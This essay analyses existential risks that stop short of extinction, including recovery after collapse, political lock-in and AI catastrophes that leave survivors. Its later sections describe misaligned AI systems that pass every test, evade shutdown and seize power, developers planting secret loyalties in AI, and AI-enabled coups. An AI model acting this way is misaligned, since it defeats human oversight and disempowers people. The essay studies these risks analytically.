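People can lose a technology even when they have examples to copy. Europeans stopped building in concrete for well over a thousand years, though the Pantheon still stood in Rome, and people on one group of Pacific islands lost the ability to make seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez replies that neither group had anything like modern libraries. She guessed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that recovery would take a couple of thousand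 years at the longest.

### Where the odds of recovery come from

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovering technological civilization at 97% to 99.99%. Her estimate depends on whether humanity would recover before natural causes drove it extinct. For the yearly risk of natural extinction, she uses one in 870,000, the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the two-million-year survival record of the genus *Homo*.

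She prints no formula, but a standard one reproduces her results. Suppose recovery takes T years on average and the chance of extinction is m per year, with both constant over time. The probability that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + mT)

For T = 100 and m = 1/870,000, the answer is 99.99%. For T = 33,000, mT is 0.038 and the answer is 96.3%. She gets 97% because she rounds T down to 30,000 years.

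| Average time to recover | Odds if extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 per year | Odds at 1 in 87,000 | Odds at 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 73% | 30% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The last two columns use the upper limits for *Homo sapiens* alone. Rodriguez also gives odds for a rate of one in 14,000, which range from 32% to 99%. Because all three rates are upper limits, the true odds could be higher for any given recovery time. But a few scattered bands on a damaged planet may be more fragile than the genus as a whole has been.

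The formula also assumes that recovery can fail only through extinction, and this assumption matters more than the choice of m. If m were zero, the odds of recovery would be 100% however long it took, because survivors who never die out would be bound to rebuild eventually. Every entry in Rodriguez's table is likewise 100% when the only limit is the end of the biosphere in about a billion years, even with a recovery time of 300,000 years.

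So the odds leave out the outcome that Ord described to Fitch, in which people survive as foragers forever. If there is a chance s that survivors never recover, the odds become (1 − s)/(1 + mT). An s of 20% would lower the 96% to 77%. The survival record roughly indicates how much time survivors would have to recover, but not whether they would be able to.

Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably "substantially wrong". By the time she published it, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change. Severe warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels.

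That worry undermines her most confident step, because the evidence that farming is easy to invent comes entirely from the past 12,000 years of stable climate. Before that, *Homo sapiens* had existed for nearly 190,000 years, apparently without settled farming anywhere. If the climate became unsuitable again, those earlier years would be the better guide to how easily people could return to farming.

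She also worries that survivors might find manuals no substitute for practical skill. They might fall into a food trap, in which a community grows barely enough to eat, so it can't risk part of a harvest on a new method, and has too few people to produce many new ideas. The first industrial revolution might also have depended on much more luck than she assumes even in her pessimistic figure.

### When civilization collapses more than once

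A rebuilt civilization could collapse again. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this in ten imagined futures, running each 200 times over 1,000 years. In their model, technology grows while a stock of resources shrinks. Civilization collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant, usually for several decades, before part of the stock returns and growth resumes.

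Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, some only once or twice and one about ten times. Civilization was active for anywhere from 38% to 100% of the 1,000 years. The results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much of the stock came back after a collapse. The rate of random disasters mattered less, except in one high-risk future.

None of this is evidence about how likely collapse is. Blanco and colleagues say they chose the recovery values to fit each story, not from observation. In six of the seven futures that always collapsed, the starting stock would last less than 700 years at the yearly rate of use, so a collapse within 1,000 years was certain before the first run. The two futures that never collapsed had no depletion and no disasters. Recovery is also automatic, so the model can't produce a permanent collapse. The model is more useful for showing which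 assumptions matter than for prediction.

A different kind of model addresses whether people ever reach lasting safety, rather than whether they recover. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) describes civilization as moving between stages. Civilization can progress from a preindustrial stage to an industrial one and then to a "time of perils", when people have weapons that could destroy civilization but live on only one planet. From there it may go extinct, fall back, or spread to other planets and eventually other stars, which Arepo treats as safety. The model's user supplies the probability of each move.

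Arepo distinguishes the present time of perils from all later ones. Later civilizations could learn from a past catastrophe and study old technology. But they would lack most of the fossil fuels we used, and would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban Missile Crisis to get back to where we are.

A follow-up post, *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, gives a worked example in which the chance of reaching the stars is 52% from the present, 23% after a collapse to preindustrial life, and 28% for a civilization that has recovered to a new time of perils. The collapse lowers the chance by 29 percentage points, which is 56% as much as extinction would. Recovering modern technology would regain only five of those points. The other 24 are lost because the example assumes that a second attempt would be more dangerous than the first.

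The post warns readers not to take these inputs seriously, and users who entered their own got very different results. Still, the example shows that a recovery estimate leaves out the rebuilt civilization's prospects. If those were the same as ours, Rodriguez's odds would make the long-term loss from a collapse at most about 3% of the loss from extinction. This ratio, Baum's w, could be far higher if the rebuilt civilization started with worse prospects. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many.

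### Peoples who regained independence

Many conquered peoples have governed themselves again. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because European empires gave up their colonies and the Soviet Union broke apart. Fiji, one of the states that Butcher and Griffiths added to their dataset, came under British rule in 1874 and became independent in 1970. But many Africans gained a say in a new state without regaining the one they had lost. A British expedition conquered the kingdom of Benin (not the modern Republic of Benin), another state they added, in 1897, and the territory became part of Nigeria when Britain left in 1960.

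The clearest difference between colonized peoples who regained independence and those who didn't is whether settlers came to outnumber them. Britons were far less than 1% of British India's population and ruled through Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so Indians had a lot of leverage once enough of them refused to cooperate. In Australia and the United States, settlers became the majority and did their own farming and fighting, so they had little need for the people they displaced.

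In 1992, more than 200 years after British settlement began, Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody, and some Aboriginal communities have since won rights to it. But Aboriginal Australians have no state of their own. We can't prove that this loss is permanent, since Poland also had no state in 1900 and regained independence in 1918. However, the conditions that ended colonial rule in India are absent in Australia, which is a better reason to expect the loss to last than the number of years that have passed.

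Countries that regained their independence often did so because of events elsewhere. Poland returned because all three powers that had divided it were defeated or collapsed in the First World War. Dozens of colonies became free within a generation of the Second World War, partly because Britain and France were exhausted and both superpowers had reasons to oppose their empires. Because these colonies shared some of the same causes, they are weaker evidence than dozens of unrelated cases would be. If humanity as a whole lost control, there would be no outside power to be defeated, exhausted or persuaded to help.

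### How tyrannies have ended

Past tyrannies also ended in ways that depended on ordinary human limits. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later. Foreign enemies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after less than four. Romania's government fell in 1989 when crowds rose against it and the army changed sides. In Iran, strikes by oil workers helped bring down the shah in 1979.

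A ruler's death or a revolution doesn't always end a tyranny. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice handed power from father to son. Iran's revolution replaced one authoritarian government with another. But every ruler so far has been mortal, and every regime has needed people to carry out its orders. No tyranny has yet been free of these weaknesses, so we can't tell from the record how long one without them would last.

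In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses why emperors and dictators couldn't keep things as they were forever, even when they wanted to. They grew old and died, new generations came with different values, governments could watch only a little of what their subjects did, and droughts or shortages disrupted their plans. Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles.

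Karnofsky's main example is a world of "digital people", meaning human minds that run on computers, though he says that misaligned AI could have similar effects. Digital rulers need not age, so they might never be replaced by successors who differ from them. They could copy themselves to monitor and police everyone else. They could also use digital error correction, keeping several copies of anything important and restoring any copy that changes. Karnofsky imagines a virtual society that resets itself if any key feature changes.

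Machines that did the work and the fighting would end rulers' need for cooperation even without digital people, and might come much sooner.

| What ended past tyrannies | How advanced AI might remove it | Why it might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | AI systems or digital people need not die | Copies could come to disagree with one another |
| Revolt | Automated monitoring could find opponents before they organise | Monitoring systems have faults that people could exploit |
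| Dependence on soldiers and workers | Machines could replace both | Machines need mines, factories and repairs, which may need people for a long time |
| Foreign rivals | One power could gain a decisive lead, or rivals could agree to divide territory | Several strong powers could keep competing |

Karnofsky adds that a society can become locked in at any time but can't reverse it, so over enough time more and more societies end up locked in. If a society had a 1% chance of becoming locked in each century, the chance that it was still open to change after 10,000 years would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, and would keep falling towards zero. The argument depends on escape being impossible. If a locked-in society had the same 1% chance of escaping each century, societies would in the long run spend only half their time locked in.

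To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need its yearly risk of ending to be below about one in 1.4 million. The empires Arbesman studied ended at a rate of one in 220 per year, about 6,500 times as high. Preventing one or two of the ways a regime can end would not be enough if the others still occurred at anything like the historical rate. A much shorter lock-in could still do permanent harm if people died out or used up something irreplaceable before it ended.

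Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the means of making a regime last could arrive close together. It gives a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improvement, begins within ten years, and says several new ways to preserve power might quickly follow. In that case, people would have little time to notice that one way of ending a regime was disappearing and protect the others.

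### Competition and lock-in

Of the things that could break up a fixed political order, rivalry seems the one technology is least likely to remove, as Karnofsky concedes. A government with total control at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky was replying to a critique that made this point on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. The critique describes a future in which populations grow until nearly everyone has to work all the time just to survive, so competition keeps any government from settling into a fixed state.

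Karnofsky offers three reasons why rivalry might end. A head start of a few months could give the first developer of advanced AI the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide space between them. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody tries. He is not confident in any of this, and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument.

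Guive Assadi warns in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition might continue and push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He calls this an "evolutionary future". His example is the rise of farming, which nobody chose for humanity as a whole, but groups that farmed outcompeted groups that didn't. A world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could.

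Two of these safeguards, a world government and a strong advantage for defenders, could also make lock-in possible. A world government could stop a destructive race, but if it went wrong there would be no rival to overthrow it. That makes it hard to say whether more central control would lower the risk overall.

Humans could permanently lose control without any one ruler being permanent, as long as none of the successive rulers gave control back. If AI systems displaced humans and then fought among themselves, power might change hands every decade without any of it returning to people. Gorillas have regained nothing from the many changes of human government. Critics who expect competition to continue therefore have a good argument against the claim that one regime would last for billions of years, but a much weaker argument that people would keep control.

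### A loss that nobody would notice

Suppose a billion people live comfortably on a peaceful Earth. They are healthy, have plenty to eat, and enjoy music, friendship and sport. Their tools and ideas have not changed for 5,000 years, and nobody minds. Their historians find no collapse, conquest or tyranny. Have they lost anything?

The answer depends on what else could have happened. Perhaps their ancestors had already reached the limits of what was possible, in which case nothing was lost. Or perhaps they could have cured ageing, settled other planets and created kinds of art and understanding that we can't imagine, until some early decision made all of that impossible. The 5,000 years of comfort would look the same in both cases. The relative likelihood used in the extinction bound would therefore be one, and even a perfect record of those years would be no evidence for either explanation.

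The historians might find a record of the decision in an archive. They would learn from it that their ancestors had turned something down, but not what it would have been worth, because measuring lost potential means comparing what happened with a future that never did.

We often make this kind of comparison on a smaller scale. When a child dies, we say that she lost decades of life, because we know how long other people live. Economists can estimate what a country has lost through bad government by comparing it with similar countries that did better, as they do with North and South Korea. They couldn't do this for a stagnant world, because there would be no other world to compare it with.

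### Whose potential?

The thought experiment also raises the question of whether this comfortable society is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definitions assume a contested answer. Bostrom's later work treats failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp say this definition puts a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war in the near future. They think few people would accept this.

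Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three views: that we should want the greatest total well-being, that humans should give rise to more capable beings, and that effects on the distant future should usually decide what we do now. They argue that most people don't share this combination, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories to which the first view belongs. They accept that an unpopular view could be right, but think it risky for a whole field to rely on one.

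Ord's definition seems to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. As Cremer and Kemp describe his position, our potential is the whole set of futures that remain possible, and people should first make humanity safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with that potential. This is the best available reply to their objection, because we don't have to agree now on which future is best, only to avoid destroying options before we have compared them.

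Cremer and Kemp don't think Ord's potential-based definition works. If people have yet to decide what their potential is, they can't know which events threaten it or when they are safe. They can't protect every option, because some conflict with others, and Ord already calls certain futures dystopias before any reflection has taken place. Cremer and Kemp also note that he counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, which someone who cares most about equality or freedom might question. The definition also sets no threshold for how much potential must be lost.

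They accept that some judgements are widely shared. Most people would want to avoid extinction, and almost nobody would choose to live in a nuclear winter. They propose studying the causes of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of which futures are good. For futures that people survive, they suggest starting with dystopias that most moral views would reject, before trying to agree on an ideal.

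Their objection convinces me that stagnation shouldn't be treated as equal to extinction, but Ord's emphasis on options still helps us assess the comfortable society. If its members could start exploring again whenever they wished, they have kept their potential but aren't using it. If something prevents them, they have lost a choice, and people with very different ideas of a good future can object to that. Disagreement about values therefore matters less for disempowerment, where people can no longer choose, than for stagnation they could end.

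## AI catastrophes that would leave people alive

AI could take away people's power to choose their future without killing them all. AI systems might seize power for themselves, or a small group might use AI to seize it. People might also gradually hand over control, or AI might help bring down civilization. Public debate often gives these outcomes the same label as extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when insiders give their "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, some mean literal extinction and others include collapse or loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the name "extinction doctrine" for a group of views that includes scenarios in which humans survive.

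### Takeover by AI systems

An AI takeover would require several failures in a row. Developers would have to build a system that plans ahead and has goals they didn't intend, and then miss the problem, perhaps because the system behaved well in every test. The system would also need access to money, computers or machines, and a way to keep running when people tried to shut it down. Sienicki and Sienicki list similar conditions and point out that evidence for one condition isn't evidence for the others. They add that the system wouldn't have to be hostile to people. It might seek control over resources because that control helps with many goals.

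Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilization over the internet.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways survivors could lose control, all described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchised people could still live pleasant lives in which nobody gave them orders, like gorillas in a well-run reserve.

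The conquest of Mexico is one precedent, since it shows that an initially weak party can win. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses another, the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, but this support did not protect him when the armed forces turned against him. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI might one day organise something similar remotely, with as few warning signs as a well-kept human conspiracy.

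Chile is a better precedent for the speed of a takeover than for its permanence. The dictator Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988, and an elected president took office in 1990. Pinochet needed Chileans to run the country and staff the army, whereas an AI might not need any people.

### Power in the hands of a few people

A small group might use AI to take over a country, or eventually the world, with systems that did exactly what the group wanted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI internally, points out that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas a few people with highly advanced AI might carry one out alone. In its example, an executive at an AI company and a handful of trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin using it for their own ends.

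Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, described three routes to one in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could subvert the AI systems inside an existing army, a private group could build its own robotic forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Developers could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while working for one person. This loyalty would be hard to detect, especially if someone added it early in development.

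On all three routes, AI would replace the people whose cooperation past tyrants needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy an enemy's weapons.

The same paper explains how a small economic lead could become a lasting one. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another on the same growth path. If both economies double every year, the leader is twice as large. If growth speeds up until they double every month, the same one-year lead amounts to 12 doublings, which makes the leader about 4,000 times as large.

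The historical record is more useful here than for any other route, because coups are common and the plotters would still be human. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Some failed because soldiers would not obey, an obstacle that machines controlled by the plotters would remove. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

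Most coups have left the population alive, and most of the resulting regimes have eventually fallen, so a coup carried out with AI would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to lock-in.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues describe a route without a coup or a power-hungry machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each company, ministry and household makes a sensible decision to replace a person with something cheaper or better, and the sum of those decisions leaves people with no influence. They make six claims:

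1. Economies, governments and other large systems shape our future. At present they give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
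4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may be better than we are at pursuing those rewards.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a problem in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument rests on the second claim, which is easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do other work. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know what to calculate. If AI can do that too, along with any new jobs that appear, wages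 may shrink and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed this up. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. AI systems are easy to copy, while training a human expert takes years. Employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. If students and employers expect machines to take over a profession, they will stop investing in its skills, making the machines look even better by comparison.

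Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. This dependence is weaker in "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from taxpayers, so they can pay less attention to what taxpayers want, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

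Oil states are the closest historical test of this argument, and the evidence from them is mixed. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Political scientists also disagree about how much oil weakens democracy elsewhere. But even an oil state needs human police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and income from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens than any rentier state has.

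Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could only spread through human minds. Some harmful ideas spread widely, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other, this limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states.

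Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on a healthy government to rein in the economy, or on voters to rein in the government, because influence between systems can be used for any purpose. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives the state more power over them.

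The argument explains convincingly why institutions have served people in the past, but is less convincing on whether they would stop once people were no longer needed. Retired people contribute little labour, yet in many countries they receive generous pensions and politicians court their votes. However, pensioners have the support of workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners also benefit from laws written when the state needed nearly everyone. We don't know whether voting rights would survive for long if voters had no economic or military leverage.

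### Collapse caused by AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single source, such as a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

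Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust their governments or each other, they can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

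| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage |
| How it spreads | Quickly, through almost everything connected to the system | Through particular groups of institutions, which then affect one another |
| Why society fails to recover | The system grows stronger and blocks attempts to stop it | Repeated damage has used up society's ability to repair itself |

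Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without causing an existential catastrophe. Like Kemp, she replies that today's world is far more connected. But this connectedness doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, and Rodriguez's estimates suggest that survivors could probably rebuild. The scenario would be worse if the wars left lasting environmental damage, or if AI systems were still operating and hostile afterwards.

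AI might also cause a collapse more directly, by helping someone make a new disease or by pushing a crisis between nuclear powers into war. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on AI and global catastrophe, calls for particular attention to cases where military AI is combined with weapons as destructive as nuclear ones. We cannot infer how often AI would set off such a shock from the record of fallen states or from the 5,000 years without a worldwide collapse.

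### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the sociological side of these slow scenarios, objecting that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group depict societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Nearly all their feedback loops make matters worse. In reality, people notice what a new technology is doing to them, form movements and sometimes riot. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and many of the workers it now threatens are skilled professionals who may be good at organising.

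Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom may act before it can. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions redirect AI development. Countries would also respond differently from one another. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI whenever it likes, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

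People might fail to resist successfully because they don't notice the threat in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents alone. The first workers to lose out may therefore blame other people. Still, it is hard to believe that nobody would notice, given how loudly people already argue about AI and jobs.

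Competition between countries is a better answer. A country that slowed its use of AI might protect its workers but fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. A protest movement in one country might therefore win everything it asked for and still not change the outcome. Resistance would still be possible, since rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make revolt harder, because a government could use it to predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička thinks they rely on this too readily. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, though, because they lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. A government with automated forces wouldn't have to worry about soldiers sympathising with the rioters.

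Some people would also side with the AI companies. Jedlička imagines "AI loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, perhaps joined by people who have grown attached to AI companions. Opponents of the companies would then be fighting their own neighbours too.

Resistance is most likely to work early, when there is less visible harm to provoke it, because each step of automation weakens people's leverage. A general strike is a serious threat while employers need workers, and an army can refuse orders while it is made up of people. Jedlička's criticism is a strong reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed uprising could permanently set a society's course, and that people could still lose control for good.

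### Would a takeover kill everyone?

People live all over the planet in very different conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why nobody would survive anywhere. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone wouldn't be easy even for an AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer's team considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics more dangerous.

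Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as many genocides have shown. An AI in that position would also be in no hurry, because it could have billions of years. This reply is more relevant to what happens after a takeover than the difficulty of killing everyone during a war, because survival would then depend mostly on the AI systems' goals.

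In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a scenario in which AI systems that go badly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive would die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

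The AI systems might kill people to win power, or to remove a threat to it afterwards. They might also cause deaths as a side effect of industry, by building so many factories and power plants that the planet became unlivable. Or they might have acquired in training some strange preference about humans, and kill or alter people to satisfy it.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
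|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industry | 25% | 15% |
| A preference for killing or altering people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The estimates for the takeover itself apply only if industry has not already caused extinction. The figures in the last column add up to about 25%.

The main reason for sparing people is that it would take little time and few resources. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI systems' expansion into space by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for the systems to spare them. He puts the chance of at least slight concern, or some outside incentive, at about 85%, and the chance that this motive would fail to protect people at about 20%. It could fail if the systems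 were impatient, were racing one another, or never got around to acting on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

The outside incentive would come from trade. An AI might later meet aliens who would reward it for having spared us. Greenblatt also considers "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI might spare humans in the hope that distant beings who want humans spared are acting in its interests.

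In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers challenged the idea that slight concern for humans could lead an AI to spare them. One pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly valued humans might likewise always find a better use for the resources. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that makes most people unwilling to kill everyone on Earth even in exchange for a galaxy. He thought an AI could plausibly have it, while his critics saw no reason to expect something so human.

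Trade is even less reassuring because, as another reader noted, distant buyers might prefer humans in storage, or in a pleasant zoo, to humans living as they choose. Greenblatt later became a little more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industry would kill most people to about 35% and putting the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%.

They also disagreed about whether coups are a good comparison. Greenblatt observed that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because mass killing provokes resistance. Critics answered that human plotters, unlike an AI, want a population to rule over. He replied that some regimes live on mineral wealth and need few of their citizens, but don't kill them all. That is a fair point, although those regimes have to sell their minerals to other countries, which might object to a massacre.

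Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect extinction. In the book's online supplement, under "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", they write that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that if such systems don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". Greenblatt agrees, but he and Soares differ over how likely AI systems are to care even slightly.

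Experiments on present systems can't settle that, because nobody knows how models' values would change as systems became powerful enough to take over. Confidence in either direction seems unjustified. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%.

### What an extinction figure leaves out

The probability that a takeover would kill everyone, x, determines how much of the danger an extinction estimate leaves out. If T is the chance of a takeover, the chance of extinction by takeover is T × x, and the chance of a takeover with survivors is T × (1 − x). Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of extinction by takeover at 5%.

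| Chance that a takeover kills everyone (x) | Implied chance of a takeover | Chance of a takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 45% |
| 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 0.3% |

Greenblatt estimates that AI takeovers with survivors are three times as likely as takeovers that cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all the risk from takeover is a risk of extinction. So two people who agree on the chance of extinction could still disagree greatly about the chance of losing control.

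The other routes widen the gap. Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AI systems gain by trading with people and largely keeping their agreements, so it leaves out much of gradual disempowerment. It also excludes coups by people. Suppose these routes and collapse together had a 10% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and one in 20 of those catastrophes ended in extinction. They would add half a percentage point to the risk of extinction and 9.5 points to the risk of a permanent catastrophe with survivors. Even with x at 95%, the chance of a catastrophe with survivors would then be about 10%, nearly twice the chance of extinction.

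Greenblatt also counts only extinctions within 300 years of a takeover. If survivors faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, they would have a 26% chance of dying out in that time, but a 99% chance within 5,000 years. People living at the mercy of AI might therefore survive the takeover but die out within a few thousand years, a short time compared with how long our species has existed.

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about x should change what people do. A takeover would still disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse, which is a strong reason to prevent one whatever the death toll. But x matters a lot to anyone who treats an estimate of extinction risk as an estimate of the total danger.

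Survival is also too weak a test of success. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts the ways humanity could survive AI into four groups: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban AI research, we reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, or extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the last case, people might be safe and still have no say over their future.

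### Do historical rates apply to AI?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected possible reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI and knew of no earlier attempt, largely because such AI has no real precedent. The rate of past conquests, which seems the obvious choice, reflects both how often someone tried and how often they succeeded. The figure of about 40% per century for state deaths comes from a world in which rulers regularly wanted their neighbours' land. How often AI systems will attempt a takeover depends instead on how developers train them, and history offers almost no evidence about that.

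History is more informative about the chance of success, but AI differs from human conquerors in at least three important ways. The first is speed. Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztec empire, long enough for the defenders to drive him out once. An AI might leave people only days to respond. But defenders could also use fast AI systems, and might spot an attack on a computer network sooner than Moctezuma could learn what the Spaniards intended.

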